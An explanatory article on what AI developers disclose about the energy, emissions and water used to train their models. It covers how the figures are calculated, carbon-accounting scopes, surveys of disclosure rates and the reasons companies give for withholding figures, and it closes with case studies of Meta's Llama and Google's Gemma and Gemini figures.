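# What AI developers disclose about the environmental footprint of training their models, and what is left out

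## What is counted when a developer states the footprint of training a model?

The environmental footprint of training an AI model consists of the electricity that training uses, the greenhouse gases that power plants and chip factories emit, and the water that evaporates from cooling systems and power stations. Some companies and research groups publish part of this footprint when they release a model, often in the model card, which describes how they made the model and how well it performs, but most publish nothing. The published figures rarely cover the same things, so a difference between two of them may reflect what each developer counted more than any difference between the models.

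To interpret a training footprint, it helps to know what work goes into a model and how developers convert computing time into kilowatt-hours of electricity, tonnes of emissions and litres of water. The energy a finished model uses to answer requests is a separate quantity, although some disclosures combine it with training energy.

### The stages of making a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. Training runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and developers measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour.

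The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, publishes its Olmo models along with their data, code and training records. Its Olmo 3 family, which has versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, is therefore a useful example of what happens at each stage of a model's development.

Developers first train small models to learn which data mixture and settings are worth scaling up. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe test models of up to 1 billion parameters, and they developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large model. Development compute is the compute used for experiments like these, for failed runs, and for models that are never released. The final training run is the run or runs that produce the released model.

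Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, is usually the largest stage. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, or roughly a million GPU-hours. Those durations include time lost to crashes and restarts.

Mid-training comes next, a shorter stage on more specialised material such as mathematics, code and worked instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, which affects what a reported figure covers. Ettinger and colleagues include mid-training, and a further stage that teaches the model to handle long documents, in the 47 days they list under "pretraining". Another developer could use "pretraining" for the first stage alone.

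Much of the data for the later stages of training is synthetic, meaning that an existing model wrote it. Generating this data occupies GPUs for long periods, even though no model is being trained. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the generation step separately in its accounts of Olmo 3 because that step ran on a different supercomputer with a different make of chip.

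Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoning model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one in each. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds; for mathematics or code, a program can check the result. Because the model has to write out every attempt in full, a large part of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating text.

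In post-training, the start of the final run is hard to identify. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the large Olmo 3 at four learning rates (the setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. A developer might count all four as the final run, or only the one used for the released model. The team also used GPUs for tests between stages and lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to unstable machines. After the release, it continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1. A footprint calculated on the day of the first release would have left out those 21 days.

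### From GPU-hours to tonnes and litres

Once a developer has decided which hours to count, the rest is multiplication:

- Energy = GPU-hours × average power per GPU × server overhead × PUE
- Carbon = energy × carbon intensity
- Water = energy × (on-site WUE + off-site WUE)
- Embodied share = manufacturing impact ÷ lifetime hours × hours used

A hypothetical training run shows how each term works. It takes 1 million GPU-hours on chips that draw 0.6 kilowatts on average, and several of the other values come from the Olmo 3 accounts.

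A GPU-hour on an old chip and one on a new chip deliver different amounts of computing and use different amounts of energy. What counts as one GPU can also vary. The AMD chips that generated Olmo 3's synthetic data have two processing units each, and Morrison and colleagues counted each unit as a separate GPU at 200 watts, compared with about 600 watts for each Nvidia H100 used for training.

The average power can come from a meter or from a data sheet, which gives the thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's rated maximum for sustained use. With a metered average of 0.6 kilowatts, the chips in the invented run use 600,000 kilowatt-hours, or 600 megawatt-hours (MWh).

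GPUs sit in servers with ordinary processors, storage and internal connections, and the servers also need switches and management machines. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, estimates that a whole server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs and that the other computing equipment adds 14% to that. Together these give a server overhead of 1.74, which brings the invented run to 1,044 MWh. Epoch AI took both values from Nvidia's specifications for the recent GB200 system, so they may fit other hardware less well. Morrison and colleagues apply them to the older H100.

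Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling, fans, pumps and losses in power distribution. The Green Grid, an industry group, devised the ratio, and ISO (2026), the international standards body, now defines it in a standard that has three levels of measurement, from basic to advanced, and a separate measure for the PUE of a design. A PUE of 1.2 stated without further detail could therefore be a metered annual average or a figure from a plan. Epoch AI uses 1.4 in its estimates because it wants the ratio at peak load. At 1.2, the invented run uses 1,253 MWh in total, a little more than twice what the chips alone used.

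To convert energy into emissions, developers multiply it by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the mass of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour. The result is usually given in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2e), a unit that puts methane and other gases on the same scale as carbon dioxide. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of models that people build from open ones, gives carbon intensities from about 0.1 kilograms per kilowatt-hour on grids with mostly hydropower to more than 0.6 on coal-heavy ones. It treats carbon intensity as the largest uncertainty in estimating a training run's emissions from outside, ahead of how heavily the GPUs were used. The invented run emits 125 tonnes on the hydropower grid and 752 on the coal-heavy one.

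Counting water takes more care because both data centres and the power plants that supply them use it. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres used per kilowatt-hour of computing. On-site WUE covers the data centre, where many cooling systems remove heat by evaporating water. Off-site WUE covers the power plants. Steam plants evaporate water for cooling, and water also evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), wind and solar plants use almost no water in operation.

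On-site and off-site WUE should be multiplied by different amounts of energy. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies on-site WUE by the servers' energy use, and off-site WUE by that energy times the PUE, since the power plant also supplies the cooling equipment. Morrison and colleagues multiply both by the building's total energy use. This shortcut doesn't affect the result for Olmo 3, because the data centre's closed-loop cooling evaporated no water. Where cooling does evaporate water, the shortcut overstates on-site water use by a factor equal to the PUE, or 20% in this example.

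A water figure can also measure either withdrawal, which is everything a facility takes from a river, well or pipe, or consumption, which is the part that does not come back, mostly because it evaporates. For American electricity, Li and colleagues give national averages of 43.8 litres per kilowatt-hour withdrawn and 3.1 consumed, a fourteenfold difference. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an analysis on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website with funding from Amazon Web Services, found that some operators report on-site water use as withdrawal, some report it as consumption, and some do not say which. It also notes that using water on site often lowers a data centre's PUE, so a better score on energy can mean a worse one on water, and vice versa.

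The invented run is assumed to have an on-site WUE of 0.5 litres, close to the average that Li and colleagues use for Microsoft's American data centres. Their off-site values are 9.5 litres in Washington, where dams supply most of the power, and 2.6 in Wyoming, which burns a lot of coal. With these values, the run consumes about 12.4 million litres on the hydropower grid and 3.8 million on the coal-heavy one. The hydropower grid emits a sixth of the carbon but uses more than three times the water, so if a developer publishes only one of the two figures, readers can't work out the other from it.

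The last term is the embodied share, the impact of making the hardware. A GPU outlives any one training run, so each run's footprint includes a share based on the hours it uses. Morrison and colleagues assume a life of four years and estimate 0.013 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per GPU-hour, which implies about 455 kilograms per GPU if the chip runs continuously. If it were idle half the time, the figure per working hour would double. They call the estimate rough because GPU manufacturers do not disclose the data. At 0.013 kilograms per GPU-hour, the invented run's embodied emissions are 13 tonnes, about a tenth of its electricity emissions on the hydropower grid and under 2% on the coal-heavy one.

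| One million GPU-hours at 0.6 kW | Hydropower grid | Coal-heavy grid |
|---|---|---|
| Energy at the chips | 600 MWh | 600 MWh |
| With servers and network | 1,044 MWh | 1,044 MWh |
| With cooling and power losses | 1,253 MWh | 1,253 MWh |
| Emissions from electricity | 125 tCO2e | 752 tCO2e |
| Embodied emissions | 13 tCO2e | 13 tCO2e |
| Water consumed on site | 0.5 million litres | 0.5 million litres |
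| Water consumed at power plants | 11.9 million litres | 3.3 million litres |

### Scopes and electricity contracts

Corporate climate reports use a different vocabulary, some of which also appears in statements about single models. Most of this vocabulary comes from the GHG Protocol, a partnership that writes the most widely used rules for greenhouse gas accounting.

The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as a diesel generator behind its data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its chain of suppliers and customers, including those from the factories that made its chips.

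The same emissions can fall under different scopes for different companies. If a developer trains a model in its own data centre on grid power, the emissions are in its scope 2. If it rents the GPUs from a cloud company, the emissions are normally in the cloud company's scope 2 and the developer's scope 3. A developer that owns no data centres can therefore train very large models and report a very small scope 2.

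Under the scope 3 rules, a company counts the full manufacturing emissions of servers and other capital goods in the year it buys them. A model's embodied share is instead calculated by spreading those emissions over the years the servers are in use, so the two figures will not match even when they are based on the same data.

A company can calculate its scope 2 emissions by two methods. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the company consumes the power. The market-based method uses the company's power contracts and certificates, each of which carries the emission rate of a particular megawatt-hour from a particular plant. Suppose the developer of the invented run, on the coal-heavy grid, buys certificates for 1,253 MWh from a wind farm in the same market. Its market-based figure falls to zero, while its location-based figure stays at 752 tonnes.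 The purchase doesn't change the 13 tonnes of embodied emissions.

A certificate differs from a carbon offset, which is a claim about tonnes of emissions that a project avoided elsewhere. For a company without contracts, the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance Executive Summary* (2015) prescribes the "residual mix", where one is available, rather than the grid average. The residual mix is the average of all the power that nobody else has claimed, so it is dirtier than the grid as a whole where buyers have already claimed much of the clean power.

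The 2015 guidance requires companies to report both numbers wherever contract data exist. But it applies to company inventories, so a developer stating the footprint of a single model can report both or choose one. The certificates do not have to match consumption hour by hour, so those for midday solar power can cover a training run at night. In a consultation that closed in January 2026, the GHG Protocol proposed hourly matching for large organisations and a rule that the clean power must plausibly be able to reach the place where it is used. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) records low support for hourly matching, especially among companies, and the Protocol's standards board has since asked for more work on several alternatives. The GHG Protocol (2026) plans to publish a joint standard with ISO at the end of 2028.

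### Four choices that separate two honest figures

The choice of which stages to count can affect the stated footprint more than all the later steps in the calculation, because those steps don't add back hours the developer left out at the start. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed framework for company accounts, leaves open whether to count failed runs, searches for good settings and fine-tuning. A developer can report only pretraining without breaking any rule, provided it discloses that limit.

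The stated footprint depends on which equipment the developer counts. For the hypothetical run, counting only the GPUs gives 600 MWh, while counting the whole facility gives 1,253 MWh. The framework also includes idle capacity, meaning machines that draw power while waiting for work. Developers also have to decide whether to count hardware manufacture.

Outsiders often find it hardest to tell whether a developer measured the power or assumed it. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, call disclosure direct when a developer states energy or emissions, and indirect when it releases enough information, such as its computing time, for others to estimate them. Their direct category includes both metered readings and estimates based on TDP and a national average for carbon intensity. TDP tends to overstate the power used. The Uptime Institute, which advises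 data-centre operators, finds that AI work does not typically keep servers close to their rated power. Morrison and colleagues report that during the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, the GPUs that generated text drew about 600 watts each, while those that updated the model drew 130 to 220 because they spent most of their time waiting.

An assumption about power draw can also be too low. *Position* assumes that a chip with a TDP of 700 watts runs at half of that, which would cut the calculated energy of the invented run by more than 40%. A high assumption about the chips does not make up for leaving out the equipment around them. A million chip-hours at the full 700 watts, with no overhead, comes to 700 MWh, a little over half of the facility's real consumption.

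Electricity accounting is the last step in the calculation and can override the result of all the earlier ones. Suppose two hypothetical developers on the coal-heavy grid each use a million GPU-hours for a final run and another million for experiments. One counts only the chips' metered electricity use during the final run and reports 360 tonnes. The other includes the experiments and the whole facility, assumes the chips draw their rated 700 watts, and reports about 1,750 tonnes. If the first developer then buys certificates for its consumption and switches to the market-based method, it can report zero.

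## How many developers publish figures, and why do most not?

Few developers disclose the energy use or emissions of training a model, and the share was lower in early 2025 than in 2022. Three research teams have counted disclosures since then, each in a different sample of models. They broadly agree, but their numbers vary a good deal with the sample and the definition of disclosure.

### Notable models since 2010

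Luccioni and colleagues made the count that goes back furthest. They took the 754 models from 2010 to the first quarter of 2025 on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which are state of the art, highly cited or historically important, and sorted them into direct, indirect and no disclosure. They found no direct disclosure from 2010 to 2018, though 17% of models came with enough information for an indirect estimate. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, when developers gave some environmental figure for 10% of that year's notable models. It then fell sharply, and by early 2025 most new notable models were again in the "no disclosure" category.

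Luccioni and colleagues link the fall to the arrival of commercial, proprietary models. They suggest that ChatGPT may have started it, since OpenAI disclosed very little about the underlying model's size or training. The timing is consistent with this, but the count alone doesn't establish the cause.

Both positive categories are broad. Direct disclosure includes rough estimates as well as measurements, so the share of models with measured figures was at most 10% even in the best year. Indirect disclosure includes any model with public weights (the file of trained parameters), because outsiders can run such a model and measure the energy it uses to answer requests. But the weights don't reveal how many GPU-hours training took, so outsiders can estimate training energy for fewer models than the indirect category suggests.

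The same team also looked at which models people use through OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models and publishes the number of tokens each model handles. Among the service's 20 most used models in May 2025, one had direct disclosure (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) and three had indirect disclosure (two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral). Measured in tokens, 84% of use went to models with no disclosure, 14% to models with indirect disclosure and 2% to models with direct disclosure.

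These percentages cover one service's customers in one month. OpenRouter's records leave out conversations in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, and including those would probably raise the undisclosed share. They also leave out open-weight models that people run on their own machines, and including those would probably lower it. The percentages weight each model by how much text it processes, which has no fixed relation to the energy used to train it. They show how rarely users of the service could look up a footprint, but they don't measure how much of the industry's training energy is undisclosed.

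### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people build other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model from each. Three of the indicators cover the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run.

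Ten companies scored zero on disclosure of energy use, emissions and water use: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored on all three. Meta stated emissions for Llama 4 but not energy or water use.

The zeros are striking because the bar was low. An estimate to one significant figure was enough, and it didn't have to separate the stages of training. A company could also earn the point without a number if it said what information it lacked and why, for instance because a cloud provider held the data. A point on these indicators therefore doesn't guarantee that a figure exists. Companies that scored zero gave neither a rough estimate nor that explanation.

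A zero also applies only to the company's flagship model as of May 2025. Google scored zero for Gemini 2.5, for example, although it has stated emissions for its smaller, open-weight Gemma models. Four of the ten companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google and OpenAI) filled in the questionnaire themselves. For the other six, Wan and colleagues searched public documents and then sent each company its draft scores to correct.

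The scores omit companies that did not take part at all. The team approached 23 companies, and only seven agreed to submit a report, half as many as in 2024. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The Index also excludes non-profit developers such as the Allen Institute, so it is not a full count of the developers that train models.

AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a company that stopped disclosing figures. In 2024 it gave the Index's team an energy range and an emissions range of 2 to 300 tonnes. In 2025 it gave neither and instead referred to the sustainability and offset programmes of its computing providers. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, which makes it harder for outsiders to work out where a model was trained and how clean the electricity was.

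Wan and colleagues also observe that developers disclose the least about computing for the models that, by Epoch AI's estimates, probably used the most of it. If that is right, the share of the industry's training energy covered by published figures is smaller than the share of its models they cover.

### Open-weight models and the versions people make from them

Developers of open-weight models have a somewhat better record, at least for the original release. *Position* audits the March 2026 model cards of ten releases on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Five were base models and five were derivatives, which are modified versions of existing models.

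| Stated in the model card | Base models | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Energy | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Emissions | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Water | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Parent model or lineage | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The sample is too small and uneven to give a rate for open models in general. Three of the five base models are Meta's, and a fourth is BLOOM, from the BigScience research project. *Position* lists emissions for the fifth, Mistral 7B, as undisclosed, so the 80% reflects the disclosure practices of only two developers. The audit does show that a model card can give emissions without energy, in which case readers can't tell whether a low figure comes from an efficient training run or a clean grid.

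The derivatives' cards named the parent model but gave no environmental figures. This matters little for the three of the five that are compressed copies, since compressing a model takes far less computing than training one. But two of the five show how later work on a model goes unreported. A company called Gradient modified Meta's Llama 3 8B to handle much longer documents, and another group, QuantFactory, then compressed Gradient's version. Meta's figures cover only the original model. Gradient and QuantFactory used their own hardware, and neither Meta nor Hugging Face has a record of the electricity they used. The larger counts also miss such models, since Epoch AI lists only notable models and the Index scores only flagships.

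How much this omission matters is uncertain. *Position* argues that many small modifications can add up to more than the original training. For the Llama 3 family, it assumes that each of 146 documented derivatives needed between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, and puts the total at 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. Those inputs do not produce that result, because 146 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each would total only 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the original. Reaching even half would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each.

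There may well be thousands of undocumented derivatives, so the conclusion could still be true, but nobody has the data to show it. *Position* itself says that a precise estimate is impossible because the makers of derivatives rarely disclose how much computing they use.

*Position* proposes a short form in each model card, with a field for the parent model, so that a site such as Hugging Face could add up the footprint of a whole family of models. The scheme would be voluntary and accept rough estimates, which is the paper's answer to the objection that reporting would burden small teams. Someone with ordinary training logs could fill in the form in under five minutes, which seems realistic for a single fine-tuning run on one GPU. A large developer that has to combine records from several clusters and months of experiments would need longer, but it also has more staff.

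### The reasons companies give

Some developers cite commercial secrecy as a reason for withholding figures. Google gave one of the fullest explanations in its answers to the Index's team about Gemini 2.5, which Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces. It declined to state how much computing the final training run took, arguing that this figure, together with the parameter count and a summary of the training data, could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Anthropic used one standard reply for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage.

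Google gave this reason for withholding computing figures but a different one for energy, so applying the secrecy argument to its energy figures is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a competitor can estimate computing from energy. In a worked example in the Index's instructions, a developer divides 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by the number of operations its chips perform per megawatt-hour and reports the rounded result, 10,000 MWh. A competitor who knows the chip can reverse the calculation and get about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter too low. In practice the competitor would also have to guess how efficiently the chips ran, but could still tell the scale of the run.

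An emissions figure published without a location gives only a very rough idea of how much computing a developer used, because the carbon intensity of electricity varies about sixfold between grids. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to withhold GPU-hours and megawatt-hours than emissions.

Luccioni and colleagues reply that other competitive industries disclose information. For example, food companies list ingredients, and healthcare providers disclose side effects and prices. The comparison has limits, since an ingredient list doesn't reveal the quantities in a recipe, and Google wants to protect quantities. IBM and Writer are more direct counterexamples, as both scored on every indicator about computing. But the IBM model assessed has only 8 billion parameters, and a company competing to train the largest models may have more to lose by disclosing.

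**There is no agreed method.** Google told the Index's team that precise and consistent measurement of energy and carbon across different AI systems was not yet technically feasible, and that no standard method existed. It also cited the lack of a standard for water, and gave its company-wide consumption instead. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reports that Savannah Goodman, Google's head of advanced energy labs, told reporters there was little consensus on how to measure the energy of answering requests, even for text generation. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, quote Maura Hodge, who leads KPMG's sustainability work in the US, as also saying that there is no standardised way to measure these emissions yet.

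The premise is correct, and the gap between 360 and 1,750 tonnes in the earlier example of two hypothetical developers shows why it matters. It is a good reason not to rank companies by their figures, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because a developer can state its method next to its number. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows how little the Index's team required. IBM multiplied its GPU-hours by the chips' rated power and a PUE of 1.3 to get 757 MWh, then applied the average US carbon intensity and a water figure measured at its own data centre. The calculation leaves out the power used by the rest of the server, but readers can see the omission and correct for it.

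Google's conduct also weakens the argument. In August 2025 it published its own method for measuring the footprint of a request, without waiting for an industry standard. Axios noted that Google did not apply the method to training.

Many developers rent their computing, so the data centre's owner has the electricity and water meters rather than the developer. Wan and colleagues introduced their rule about missing information partly because companies had raised this problem with them, though they do not name the companies. OpenAI told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was coordinating with its data-centre partners before it had to report company-wide emissions, which suggests that it needs their data.

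Renting computing can explain why a developer gives no water figure or leaves cooling out of its energy figure, but not why it discloses nothing. A tenant generally knows how many GPU-hours it has used, and it can estimate energy from them or publish them so that others can. Writer rents its computing and still met all three environmental indicators. The explanation also doesn't apply to Google, Amazon and the other companies that told the Index's team they train on their own clusters.

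Companies that declined to take part in the Index gave Wan and colleagues reasons that concern transparency in general more than energy. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for such information than consumers do, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

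### Motives that outsiders infer

Observers have also suggested that companies stay silent because they fear their figures would be misread and because investors don't press them to publish. These are inferences, as neither reason comes from a company's own explanation.

Luccioni and colleagues suggest that exaggerated estimates damage developers' reputations and make them even less willing to disclose. The nearest thing to a company statement on this is Google's complaint about "comparative public scoring" of energy use, which implies some worry about how readers would use a figure. The worry has a basis, since journalists have turned a narrow estimate into the claim that training a model emits as much as five cars. A developer that counts its experiments and its whole data centre will also look worse than a rival that counts only its chips.

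But withholding figures does not prevent misreading. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the claim that a request takes three watt-hours or ten times as much energy as a Google search. The developer had not provided a figure, so the press used one that came from a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI.

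The case for the second motive comes mostly from investors, lawyers and academics. In August 2026, Raimonde and Maxwell reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published no emissions figures, net-zero pledges or sustainability reports, although both were preparing to go public. Amanda Urquiza, a lawyer who advises companies before they go public, told them that big institutional investors were pressing companies less on sustainability. Funds with an environmental or social focus took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. Todd Cort, who lectures on sustainability at Yale, asked what incentive a company has to discuss a climate risk when neither the law nor its shareholders require it to.

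Some investors still press for climate disclosure. Jonas Kron of Trillium Asset Management said that about a quarter of Big Tech shareholders have recently voted for better disclosure, fewer than in the early 2020s but more than before the Paris Agreement of 2015. Kristin Hull of Nia Impact Capital said that European investors were asking about emissions as much as ever.

Weak pressure from investors may help to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic had no company-wide reports, but it explains much less about why developers don't publish figures for individual models. In 2022, soon after that money peaked, developers still gave no direct figure for nine out of ten notable models. Google and Amazon, which publish company-wide emissions and have net-zero goals, scored zero on the Index's environmental indicators. The investors' demands seem to have produced annual reports that cover whole companies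 without separate figures for training any one model.

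## What have the large AI companies said about particular models?

Besides IBM and Writer, several well-known developers have published environmental figures for particular models or products, but they measured different things. Meta gives GPU-hours and tonnes of emissions for its Llama models. Google has given emissions in tonnes for its small Gemma models, but for Gemini it has published only the footprint of a single prompt. Mistral combined training and use in one total, while Salesforce has begun to estimate each stage separately. OpenAI has given a figure for an average ChatGPT query.

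### Meta: GPU-hours and an assumed power

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. In their model card, Meta (2025) reports 7.38 million GPU-hours of pretraining on Nvidia H100 chips and assumes that each chip drew its rated 700 watts. It estimates location-based emissions of 1,999 tonnes. It puts market-based emissions at zero, because it matched all its electricity use with purchases of clean and renewable power.

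The card gives neither the total energy nor the carbon intensity, but readers can calculate a rough value for each:

- 7.38 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 5,166 MWh
- 1,999 tonnes ÷ 5,166 MWh = 0.387 kilograms per kilowatt-hour

According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the Foundation Model Transparency Index's team did not give Meta the point for energy because the model card lists power in watts but no energy total. Meta could have earned the point by multiplying power by training time and reporting the result.

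The implied carbon intensity is very close to 0.385, the US average that Meta's researchers used in *LLaMA* (2023), their paper on the first Llama models. They ignored where the data centre was so that they could compare several models as if all had trained in the same place. Meta calls the Llama 4 figure location-based, which should mean that it reflects the grids that supplied the power, but the card does not name the data centres. Meta may have used a national average again.

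The overhead is also unclear, because Meta says it adjusted the chip power for "power usage efficiency", presumably PUE, but gives no value. If it applied a PUE of 1.1 to the 700 watts, the energy total rises to about 5,680 MWh and the implied carbon intensity falls to 0.352. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's table for the previous generation, lists 39.3 million GPU-hours at 700 watts and 11,390 tonnes, which implies an intensity of 0.414. Meta must have changed the carbon intensity, the PUE or both between the two generations, but readers can't tell which.

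The cards link to another company's methodology. In NVIDIA's copy of the Llama 4 card, *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025), the link leads to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, a paper by Google researchers and others about Google's systems. In a 2024 Hugging Face thread, *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, the user mrchrisadams noted the same link in the Llama 3.1 card and asked whether it was correct. Another user pointed to the Llama 2 paper instead, and the thread contains no reply from Meta.

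The older Llama 2 paper explains more than the Llama 4 model card. Meta's researchers estimated that pretraining Llama 2 emitted 539 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, based on 3.3 million GPU-hours on A100 chips rated at 350 or 400 watts. They warned that actual power draw varies with how heavily a chip is used, and that their estimate left out network equipment, the rest of the server, cooling, and hardware manufacturing. The Llama 4 card has no such list of exclusions. For Llama 3.1, the European Open Source AI Index notes that Meta disclosed energy and environmental impact in the model card but not in the accompanying paper, where a method would normally appear.

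Meta's figures have also come to cover less of the work. For the first Llama models, Meta estimated that about five months of development on 2,048 GPUs used 2,638 MWh and emitted 1,015 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The Llama 4 total covers only pretraining, although Meta also ran fine-tuning and evaluation on its own infrastructure. Stanford CRFM found no figure for computing that included experiments.

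Meta's researchers still make broader estimates elsewhere. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a Meta model that analyses images, gives a rough total of 9 million GPU-hours and 2,600 tonnes of emissions for the whole project. Both are higher than the Llama 4 figures, even though the main DINOv3 model has only 7 billion parameters. A reader who missed the difference in scope could conclude that training a fairly small vision model took more computing and produced more emissions than training Meta's main language models.

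Comparing one Llama generation with the next is risky too. Stated emissions fell by 82% from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4. Some of that drop reflects a real change in design, because the Llama 4 models have a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token, while the largest Llama 3.1 model uses all 405 billion. Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters as Scout but took fewer than half the GPU-hours to train, because Meta trained it on 22 trillion tokens and Scout on 40 trillion.

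But Meta also trained a much larger model in that generation, Llama 4 Behemoth, which uses 288 billion parameters at a time. Meta used it to improve Scout and Maverick through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The 7.38 million GPU-hours don't include Behemoth's training. The 82% fall therefore compares a Llama 4 total that omits the largest model with a Llama 3.1 total in which the largest model accounts for 8,930 of the 11,390 tonnes.

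A model card can also repeat figures that describe other models. Meta released Llama 3.3, a single model with 70 billion parameters, in December 2024. Willison (2024) quoted its card as giving 39.3 million GPU-hours and 11,390 tonnes, exactly the totals for the three Llama 3.1 models together. Llama 3.3 was the only one of OpenRouter's 20 most used models that Luccioni and colleagues classed as having direct disclosure, and even its figures were not specific to it.

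Meta adds in its model cards that because it releases the models openly, others will not have to repeat the training. This is a fair point about anyone who would otherwise have trained a similar model, but it doesn't reduce the emissions from Meta's own training, and nobody has counted how many training runs the Llama releases prevented. Meta itself replaced Llama 3.1 with newly trained models within a year.

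### Google: metered training for Gemma, a prompt for Gemini

Google's Gemma figures start from better data than Meta's but are harder to check. *Gemma* (2024) puts the emissions from pretraining the first two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, at about 131 tonnes. Google's researchers started with the hourly energy use that its data centres reported for TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. They scaled this up to include the data centres' other energy use, then matched each hour's use with emissions data for the same hour and the same part of the data centre. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives 1,247.61 tonnes for the next generation, calculated in the same way.

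Hourly emissions data reflect whether a run used power at noon or at night, which an annual average cannot show. But neither report's emissions statement gives the chip-hours, energy, PUE or location, or divides the total between models. The second total is more than nine times the first. More computing probably explains much of the difference, but readers can't rule out a dirtier grid. Meta's figures, by contrast, let readers replace an assumption they distrust and repeat the calculation.

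Google scaled the energy to cover what it takes to "create and maintain" the data centre, which could mean only cooling and power losses or could include part of the construction. It also does not say whether the emissions are location-based or market-based. In the reports, Google describes its data centres as carbon neutral through efficiency, renewable energy purchases and offsets. Since the reported emissions are well above zero, they probably do not account for all of those purchases and offsets. Google also claims that its experiments are carbon neutral, but does not state their emissions.

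Google trained its Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, by distillation, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). A footprint total for pretraining those models alone would not include the training of the model they learned from.

Google has published a detailed study of the environmental impact of using Gemini, its main commercial family of models. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity in May 2025, emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water. They measured power at the machines' power supplies, added the energy used by idle machines kept ready for sudden demand and by the data centre's overhead, and divided by the number of prompts.

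| Part of the 0.24 watt-hours | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 |

When Google's team counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the result fell to 0.10 watt-hours. The choice of what to count therefore changed the figure by a factor of 2.4.

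The emissions figure depends on Google's electricity contracts. Elsworth and colleagues use Google's market-based average for 2024, 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, and give the location-based average as 345. If they had used the location-based average and kept the same amount for hardware, their figure for the median prompt would be about 0.09 grams instead of 0.03. The water figure covers cooling at the data centre and leaves out water use at power plants.

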